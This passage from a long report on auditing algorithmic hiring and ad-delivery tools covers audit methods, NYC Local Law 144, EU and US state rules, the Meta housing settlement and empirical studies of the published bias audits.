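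White-box access helps most when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. If the model marks down graduates of one small women's college, a black-box tester will probably never try that college. In a simple model with 300 features, a reviewer can read the weight on each one in an afternoon. A large neural network has no single weight for a college, but the reviewer can calculate how a small change in each part of a CV would affect the score, then run paired tests on the parts that affect it most.

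Even a complete copy of the model would not include the employer's cut-off. In a 2024 paper that Galdón-Clavell cites, Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how people developed the system and how an organisation uses it.

An agency without engineers can get help from outside researchers. The Défenseur des droits asked a university research team to analyse the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks such as data entry. The agency's investigation found that the platform discriminated in recruitment by nationality, place of residence and the location of a worker's bank account.

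Vendors object to white-box access mainly because a leaked model is easy to copy. On-site access is a reasonable answer. The reviewer works at the vendor's office, on a computer with no internet connection, and can inspect the weights and run any test. The reviewer takes away only results that the vendor has had a chance to check for trade secrets, and a confidentiality agreement has to cover what the reviewer remembers. On-site review takes staff time on both sides, and the reviewer may have only a few days to finish.

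The arrangement also lets the vendor choose which model to put on the computer. To check that this model matches the live product, the reviewer can send 200 CVs through the live product beforehand, keep the scores, and run the same CVs on site. If the scores differ by more than ordinary variation, the vendor needs to explain why.

### Logs without a model, and a model without applicants

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's employment agency used five years of logs, without access to the software's inner workings. It followed candidates through seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to a staff member, who chooses keywords and filters. A commercial platform, TalentClue, runs the search and returns a list of profiles. The staff member picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

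Besides the gaps by salary and working hours, the audit found differences between sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose. The vacancies the agency matched to women also had minimum salaries averaging €1,147 less than those it matched to men. Women's average was lower within 15 of the 20 sectors, so their concentration in low-paid sectors can't fully explain the gap.

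Results for smaller groups are less certain. The agency shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates and 6.48% of those from outside the EU, but the auditor had no data on language skills or recognition of foreign qualifications. The paper also reports that the non-EU group had 242 people and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. That is less than one person, so one of the figures must refer to something else.

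Missing records made it harder to separate the platform's effect from the staff's. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which keywords they used, or whom a search left out. TalentClue's method of matching and ranking candidates is secret, even from the agency that uses it.

A paired test could have filled part of this gap. The auditor could have added matched profiles of invented men and women and run identical searches. If the women's profiles ranked lower, the platform would be at least partly responsible. If they ranked equally, the auditor could have focused on the staff's keywords and shortlists. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies keep records of search terms, which would be inexpensive. She also recommends that they insist on access to a vendor's documentation and test results before they buy.

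Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* has the opposite limitation. He could query the models freely but had no real hiring decisions, so he trained a simple classifier on US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as passing a screening. The classifier could use sex, race and whether someone was 40 or over, as well as education, working hours and type of employment. It learned the inequalities in the data and passed women at 0.078 times the rate of men.

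The audit scores each person twice and calculates the difference:

$$\Delta = s(\text{actual person}) - s(\text{same person with the protected traits set to a baseline})$$

The method needs only two queries per person, one with the person's actual traits and one with each tested trait set to a baseline, which is meant to be the favoured group. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. One woman scored 28.1 and failed, but would have scored 66.3 and passed at the baseline. A rejected applicant could use such a result to dispute her own case, which she can't do with a group's pass rate.

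About 8% of the decisions flipped. Only 0.9%, or roughly 130 of the 14,653 people in the test, changed from rejections to passes. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of these people, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group. But the audit has already calculated which rejections would become passes, so a reviewer could find all of these people by reading just those roughly 130 files. The study's high detection rates have the same problem, because the study uses the same calculation to define biased decisions and to find them.

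The other 7.1% flipped in the opposite direction, passing when they would have failed at the baseline. This is strange if the baseline is the favoured group for every trait. The likely cause is age, because the study treats people aged 40 and over as disadvantaged, although they tend to earn more than younger people. An auditor using this method should check the direction of each trait separately.

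The study's most useful result for a reviewer is that the correction achieved little. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's rose from 0.078 to only 0.449. The same correction on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, raised the ratio for race from 0.645 to 0.703. Much of the inequality remained because features he had counted as merit, such as working hours, are related to sex and race.

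### What changes along with a name

Paired tests of CVs have the same limitation. The model in the earlier career-break example would show no bias in such a test, because changing "John" to "Jane" on a CV would not change its score. Yet it passed a far smaller share of the real women than of the real men, because it penalises career breaks, which are more common in women's work histories. Jane's CV keeps John's work history, so the test misses this.

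The reviewer could also add a career break to Jane's CV, but the employer would then no longer consider the two CVs equally good, which raises the same dispute as the choice of controls in a regression. It makes sense to run the test with and without the break. A gap when only the name changes suggests that the tool treats women differently. If the gap appears only when the career break is added too, the employer should have to show that breaks matter for the job.

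Changing a name can also change more than the trait being tested. Replacing "Gary" with "Olivia" changes the applicant's apparent sex, but also suggests someone several decades younger. A name common among Black Americans may suggest a particular region, religion or family income as well as race. If the score falls, the reviewer knows that the tool responded to the name, but not which association caused the drop. The reviewer can reduce this problem by choosing names that match on age and social background, and can ask a sample of people what each name suggests to them. However, the model may have learned associations that differ from theirs.

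Individual names can also affect scores, perhaps because one excellent employee in the training data was called Jared. Suppose a tool has no overall bias, but each name typically moves the score by two points in a random direction. A test with one man's name and one woman's name will then typically show a gap of about 2.8 points. Sending the same two names a thousand times only measures that accidental gap more precisely. Using 20 names for each sex reduces the typical gap to about 0.6 points.

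Age is probably the hardest trait to change convincingly. The form in the iTutorGroup case had a box for the date of birth, so the applicant could change only that. On a CV, a 60-year-old may have 35 years of experience, which a 30-year-old can't match. If the reviewer gives both applicants eight years, the older one has either a very long gap or a recent change of career, which may itself affect the tool's output. Leaving early jobs off the older applicant's CV avoids the gap, but then the only signs of age may be a few dates, and the reviewer learns little about how the tool treats older people who list every job.

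## When an outside auditor is required

Few laws require a company to let an outsider examine its AI system, and US federal employment law is not one of them. An employer can be liable under Title VII for what a hiring tool does, but the law doesn't require an independent check before the tool is used. The Uniform Guidelines call for validation studies in some cases, but the employer can run those itself.

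When a company must use an outside auditor, the reason is usually where the job is, how large the company is, or what it agreed to in a settlement. Many more rules require an assessment that the company can do itself. The table covers both types of requirement. The Colorado row describes the act as the legislature passed it in 2024.

| Rule | Outsider required? | Who must comply | How often | What the audit or assessment examines | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
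|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Every year | Pass rates or scores by sex and race | The public, in summary | No action required under this law |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Every year | Compliance with the act, including duties on discrimination risks | Regulators, and the public without confidential parts | The platform must respond within a month, and the European Commission can investigate |
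| Meta's 2022 housing settlement | Yes | Meta | Every four months | Who saw housing adverts, by sex and estimated race | The Justice Department, which published the reports | Meta had to explain and fix it, and two failures running could lead to court |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools (from December 2027) | No | Vendors | Before sale and after a substantial change | The vendor's documentation and quality system | Authorities, on request | The vendor must fix the tool before selling it |
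| California privacy rules | No | Larger businesses that use automated hiring decisions | Before starting, then at least every three years | Risks and benefits of using personal data this way | State regulators, on request | No automatic ban |
| Colorado, 2024 act | No | Deployers | Every year | Risks of algorithmic discrimination | The attorney general, on request | The deployer must report discrimination within 90 days |

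### New York City's Local Law 144

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in New York City unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gave the CV score and a recruiter's rating equal weight could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply. The city's FAQ, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law doesn't cover searching a database for people who haven't applied for the job.

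If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, which the Uniform Guidelines leave out. The auditor may skip the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate. The auditor must also report how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown.

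If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. Comparing scoring rates can hide the effect of a high cut-off. In the earlier example, the women's average score was 0.3 standard deviations below the men's, and a cut-off that passed 5% of men gave a ratio of 0.52. If equal numbers of men and women apply, about 56% of the men and 44% of the women score above the median, so the auditor reports a ratio of 0.79.

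The required calculations don't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 55 could still have perfect ratios by sex and race.

The auditor must normally use records of the tool's real decisions, which can come from several employers. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job, although pooling different jobs can hide a gap between groups or create one. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data and explain where it came from. DCWP has chosen not to define "statistically significant". The auditor may not guess applicants' race or sex from their names.

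The employer then publishes a summary on its website with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group. It must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits, and DCWP confirms that it requires no specific action after any result. One example in DCWP's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny (16 men and 12 women), but even with thousands of applicants, the employer could publish these results and keep using the tool. Fines are for breaking the rules on audits, publication and notices. They can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

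A bad ratio can create legal trouble for an employer, because other discrimination laws still apply and a rejected applicant can quote the published figure. Workday has kept its bias tests secret by having lawyers run them, but an employer can't keep secret a summary it has to post online. The law therefore gives applicants some evidence they would otherwise lack. It also gives employers a reason to prefer the narrowest audit the rules allow.

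### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Facebook and LinkedIn exceed it, but a company that makes CV-scoring software would normally fall far below it.

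The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act. One of these is to assess and reduce the risks that its algorithms and advertising systems pose to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. For Facebook's job adverts, an auditor could check whether Meta had looked for differences in who saw them and what it did about any it found. But the act sets no limit on how unevenly adverts can be shown to men and women, so the auditor has to judge whether the company's response was adequate.

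The audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It sends this report and the audit report to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publishes both, without confidential material, within three months of receiving the audit. The Commission can open its own investigation and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act, but a negative opinion is not in itself a penalty.

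### Why the AI Act lets hiring vendors assess themselves

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool does its own assessment and doesn't need an outside auditor, even though the act classes hiring tools as high-risk. The vendor checks that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the act's requirements, and that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can sell the tool with the EU's CE mark. It has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

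The act requires assessment by notified bodies, its official outside assessors, mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers limited their role partly because few organisations had experience of certifying AI. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools.

Self-assessment should catch missing documents and skipped tests. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that the vendor doesn't recognise as one. A vendor that believes past hiring decisions are a good measure of ability will probably approve its own use of them as labels. A market surveillance authority could disagree, but by then employers may have used the tool on thousands of people.

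### California and Colorado

Neither of California's two main sets of rules on AI hiring requires employers to hire an outside auditor. Employers that screen applicants with AI in the state still face an "increasingly complex compliance landscape", according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

The civil rights rules of October 2025 encourage employers to test for bias, by making such testing relevant if someone sues, but don't require it. Separate regulations from California's privacy agency, in force since January 2026, require a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring to write a risk assessment. Businesses that were already using the technology this way have until the end of 2027. The assessment weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, which can include discrimination.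 The business can write the assessment itself, but must give the full report to the agency or the attorney general on request.

Colorado's 2024 act, which the legislature has since reopened, called for an annual impact assessment but did not require an outside auditor. The deployer could do the assessment itself or choose a contractor to do it. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that it was unclear what information the assessment needed.

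### The Meta housing settlement

A government can also impose an outside reviewer on a single company as part of a settlement. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, by letting its algorithms use traits such as sex and race to decide who saw housing adverts. The two sides filed a settlement at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty then available, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. More importantly, Meta promised to build a "variance reduction system" and let an outside reviewer check the results every four months.

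**The metric.** An advertiser chooses whom to target, such as adults in one city. Everyone who fits and has recently seen an advert on Meta's platforms is in the eligible audience, and people who see more adverts count for more. Meta works out each group's share of this audience, then its share of the times the housing advert actually appeared (its "impressions"). The variance is half the sum of the differences:

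$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\left|\text{eligible share} - \text{delivered share}\right|$$

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 60% of impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, meaning one impression in ten would have to move from a woman to a man to match the eligible audience. To reduce the variance, Meta's system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in the automatic auctions that decide which advert each person sees. Meta took users' sex from their profiles and estimated their race from surnames and postcodes.

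A 10% variance can mean a large gap for a minority group. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% other, and the impressions are 70%, 13%, 12% and 5%. The variance is 10%, but relative to their share of the eligible audience, Black users saw the advert 0.56 times as often as white users. That would concern a reviewer who applied the four-fifths rule, because the ratio is below 0.8.

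**The targets and results.** The settlement did not require every advert to meet the limit. It set a minimum share of adverts that had to have a variance of at most 10%, and another for 5%. The firm Guidehouse acted as the outside reviewer, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Share of adverts within the limit | At least 300 impressions: target | Result | Over 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
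|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse recalculated each figure from totals Meta supplied for each advert, and its answers matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse could not get records of individual users or impressions, so it also invented 10 million combinations of surname and area to check how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up the results.

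Guidehouse found that some samples of eligible users were smaller than Meta had requested and that some adverts had inconsistent impression counts. It therefore recalculated the results as if every seriously affected advert had failed. The largest drop was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. This is a good way to deal with imperfect data because it shows that the known problems could not have changed the conclusion.

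The reviewer's check could not reveal errors in the totals themselves. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the reviewer had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and ran no test adverts, so it had little way to check who had actually seen the adverts Meta delivered.

The same researchers also criticise the targets. The variance counts impressions, so Meta could reduce it by repeatedly showing an advert to the same few men. Meta could also reduce it by showing the advert to fewer women, which would not help any man find a flat.

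Every advert also counts equally, however many impressions it gets. Suppose 920 small adverts get 2,000 impressions each and 80 large ones get a million each. A company that fixed only the small ones would have 92% of its adverts within the limit, enough to meet the 91.7% target for sex, but those adverts would account for about 2% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the terms allowed this, but they don't show that Meta did it.

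The researchers then bought pairs of identical adverts, one with the system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but the adverts that used it reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting the advertiser's budget instead reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The researchers used only tools available to any advertiser. Guidehouse had more information from Meta but none about costs, and its job was to verify the agreed figures. The scope of an auditor's contract can therefore matter as much as its access to information.

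Meta's agreement with the Justice Department had a four-year term, and the department gave 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight. The list of court filings in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows none after January 2023. It seems neither side had asked the judge to resolve a dispute or end the agreement early by November 2025. Meta's duties applied only during the agreement's term, so after June 2026 it no longer had to run the system or pay a reviewer. No court ruled on whether its adverts had been discriminatory. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover.

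### Six AI companies' voluntary audits

In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September. Each must also set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

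A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal reports no penalties for missing the dates. A company that breaks a public promise to the White House may still face political consequences.

An audit of internal controls has a different purpose from a bias audit. The auditor would typically check whether a company has rules for testing and releasing its models, and whether its staff follow them. The findings would be almost no help in judging whether a CV scorer built on one of those models treats women fairly. If a vendor advertises that its language model comes from an "independently audited" company, the employer should ask what the auditor examined.

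### How independent the auditor is

The company under review pays the auditor in New York, under the Digital Services Act and in the Meta settlement. The rules differ much more on who chooses the auditor. In New York, the employer picks one, or the vendor picks one for all its customers, and either can switch firms the next year. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act also choose their own auditors. Meta had to propose a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness, but the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) let the government reject Meta's choice and suggest someone else, and a judge would decide if they couldn't agree. Meta proposed Guidehouse, and the government accepted.

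The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from outside AI. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Other factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

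An auditor may hesitate to criticise a client that also buys its consulting services. The Digital Services Act has the strictest rules on this. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months after the audit. It also can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Meta's reviewer could not be a firm that either side had already used in the case, and it had to disclose other work for either side in the previous five years.

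New York bars anyone from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. It is less clear whether this excludes a firm that earns ten times its audit fee from advising the same employer on something else.

Platforms must give their auditors access to all relevant data and to their premises, and must answer the auditors' questions. Guidehouse was entitled to the information "necessary to verify compliance" and could contest a refusal through several rounds of talks that might end in court. Local Law 144 gives the auditor no comparable right. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can refuse to take part, citing trade secrets, because the law puts every duty on the employer. The employer may then be unable to use the tool legally, so its best protection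 is to get the vendor's written agreement to cooperate before buying.

An auditor in New York City reports to whoever hired it and has no duty to warn the city about a bad result. Guidehouse sent its findings to the Justice Department and Meta at the same time, and had to explain in detail why if it could not verify Meta's compliance. Meta could mark information as confidential but could not withhold it from the department on those grounds.

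DCWP does not approve or list auditors, so employers can't consult it to check whether a firm is competent. Local Law 144's penalties are aimed at employers, and an auditor that miscalculates would mainly risk a contract dispute and damage to its reputation. The AI Act is far stricter with notified bodies, which need official designation and liability insurance. Those safeguards don't help job applicants, because notified bodies don't assess ordinary hiring tools.

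### Private auditors or public inspectors

Technical skill is a strong argument for private auditors. Many equality bodies have no engineers and the EEOC has lost statisticians, while a specialist firm can spread the cost of its experts over many clients. Private firms can also check far more tools than the EEOC, which could hardly examine thousands of employers' software each year. Annual audits are also less exposed to politics. The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact charges after a change of president, but New York employers still have to publish their ratios.

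One argument for public inspectors is that they can compel cooperation. An EEOC investigator can subpoena an unwilling vendor and examine issues that nobody raised at the start, whereas a private auditor normally answers the question in its contract using the data it receives. Public inspectors also have no client to lose. Agencies can hire experts when they need them, as the French equality body did when it asked university researchers to analyse a platform's algorithms. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division.

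A law can give private auditors rights of access, as the Digital Services Act does, but those rights are less useful if an auditor is afraid to use them against the company that pays its fee. Public inspectors are not always effective either. New York State's comptroller has called DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". That criticism also weakens the case for private audits, because an employer is more likely to skip an audit if nobody checks.

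A mixed system looks better than either. An agency could choose the auditor, the company could pay through a central fund, and inspectors could redo a random sample of the audits. Even if inspectors rechecked only one audit in 20, an audit firm that does 40 audits a year would have about an 87% chance of having at least one rechecked. But this would deter careless work only if the agency could fine the firm or bar it from further audits.

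## What New York City's mandatory bias audits have shown

Since Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, researchers have counted the bias audits that New York employers post online, interviewed auditors and reanalysed the published figures. State auditors have investigated how the city enforces the law. The results are mostly discouraging, although some of the worst-looking figures are weaker evidence against the law than they seem.

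### Counting the employers that posted an audit

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for the documents it requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling applicants about a hiring tool from 13 (3%).

The law covers a tool only if its output carries enough weight in an employment decision, and each employer judges that for itself, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 had a covered tool. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, and if 200 did, 9%. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. They list seven explanations for a missing document, which have different legal consequences.

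| Possible explanation | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
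| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Employers have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help the people suing.

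The same incentive may make hiring tools look better in published results than they are, because an employer that expects a bad ratio can decide that its tool is exempt. In 13 reports the researchers collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest employers' discretion may be part of the reason.

The law is supposed to let applicants avoid biased tools, but it gives them few ways to do so. An employer has to tell applicants about the tool, but doesn't have to offer another way to apply unless another law requires it, such as one protecting people with disabilities. An applicant who finds the audit and dislikes the results may have no choice but to look for a different job.

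Later counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 published audits for the law's first six months. By November 2024, another team had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so comparing the two percentages doesn't give a compliance rate either.

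### What auditors told researchers

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick flattering data or follow the rules in a way that defeated their purpose.

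Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, and some may have arisen only because the law was new. Audit firms also have a financial interest, since a stricter law could bring them more work. But a firm takes some commercial risk when it admits that it struggled to get the data for the audits it sells.

Much of this room for interpretation comes from gaps in the city's rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. One auditor could examine who gets a high score from the CV scorer, and another who remains after a recruiter has checked the scores. If the recruiter advances many women with low scores,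 the second audit will show better results for women.

### What 116 audits contained

The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The team collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that has pressed for stronger audits. The team published its data and code, so others can check the analysis for bias.

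The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the team knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city. Some employers posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the team saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out.

Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, meaning records of the tool's real decisions. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows only when there are too few real records. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% had used.

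Some of the test data had nothing to do with the tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. If an auditor gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women random scores, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will nearly always be above 0.9. The result would be the same whether or not the tool was biased. In another audit, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

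Historical data have a different weakness, because auditors can pool them across employers and jobs. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Results for one employer's jobs may differ greatly from the pooled average. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales jobs but 0.65 in architecture and engineering, although the 0.65 figure covers only eight jobs.

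Several employers posted audits with many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because the reports don't explain the repetition. They think audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. DCI Consulting carried out all the audits with duplicates, and all but one of these audits described HireVue tools.

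Pooling is legal, so the duplicates may be too. But the figures in JetBlue's audit may largely describe people who applied elsewhere, and someone applying to JetBlue would naturally assume they show how JetBlue treats its own applicants.

The team also found identical results within a single report. Some HireVue audits sorted applicants into three tiers and reported results for two cut-offs, one below the top tier and one below the middle tier. For some groups the results were the same at both cut-offs, which could mean that nobody in the group was in the middle tier. This kind of duplicate seems much less worrying, because reporting two cut-offs is more informative than reporting one.

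The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some audits. At least two of the 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period as their 2023 versions, so they probably analysed much the same decisions. The reports often omitted the tool's version, so it's hard to know whether a change in the ratios came from a new model or new applicants.

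Other basic facts were missing. In 86% of audits, the team couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. They couldn't find the type of job in 62% of audits or the auditor's name in 3.4%.

### Low ratios, and ratios that should be impossible

More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, even though 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Both figures are possible because an audit can report 20 or more ratios, one for each sex, each race and each combination of the two. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one that did.

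The 53% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios probably come from very small groups, and none came from comparing men with women overall. When the researchers looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined, 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

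Since the group with the highest rate is the benchmark, no ratio should be above 1. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. In one audit, the auditor seems to have considered only groups that made up more than 2% of the data. In most of the other cases, the way DCI combined its data sometimes led it to compare everyone with a group that didn't have the highest rate.

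Whether an auditor includes a very small group can change the audit's conclusion. Suppose a tool selects 42% of Black applicants, 50% of white applicants and 60% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The ratio for Black applicants is 42/60, or 0.70, if the auditor uses the small group for comparison, and 42/50, or 0.84, if the auditor leaves it out. Leaving it out is statistically reasonable, because the 60% may be based on five people. But an auditor who makes this decision after seeing the data can determine whether the tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.80.

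In some audits, the selection rate didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, even though all three figures were in the same table. Rounding could explain only some of these discrepancies.

The audit results for two of HackerRank's tools had to be read differently, and the researchers excluded both from their analysis. One of the tools detects plagiarism, so being "selected" is bad for the applicant. If such a tool flags 6% of one group and 3% of another, the standard calculation uses the group flagged more often as the benchmark, so the group with the lower ratio is better off.

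Some vendors and auditors still drew sweeping conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

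### Why the median can hide a gap

For tools that score applicants, the law's "scoring rate" counts the applicants who score above the median, which treats every employer as if it advanced the top half. An employer that interviews the top 5% has to publish the same calculation as one that rejects only the bottom 10%.

Suppose the CV scorer rates equal numbers of men and women, the median score is 65, and half of each group scores above it. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. Employers with cut-offs of 50 and 80 could both post that audit, although their actual ratios are 0.94 and 0.50.

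Using the median can also make a tool look more biased than it is in practice. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.67. But if the employer rejects only people with very low scores, and 95% of each group pass, the tool has almost no effect on the balance of men and women.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) explain in *Local Law 144* that the city compared the groups' average scores in an earlier draft, before it settled on the median. They argue that neither method can reliably detect bias, because two groups can have the same average or the same share above the median while their scores differ elsewhere. Both measures seem to underestimate bias in their theoretical examples. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which later carried out the audits for about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection, so even one of the law's busiest auditors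 considered the law's main measure for scoring tools inadequate.

Using the employer's real cut-off would be more accurate, but no single cut-off represents every employer in a pooled audit. Some pymetrics clients wanted two categories of applicant and others wanted three or five, which suggests different cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. If an employer published its cut-off, readers could find the matching impact ratio on a chart that showed the ratio at every cut-off.

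### How missing data widen the range

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The impact ratios exclude them, but the audit must report how many there were, so readers can work out how much including them could change the ratios.

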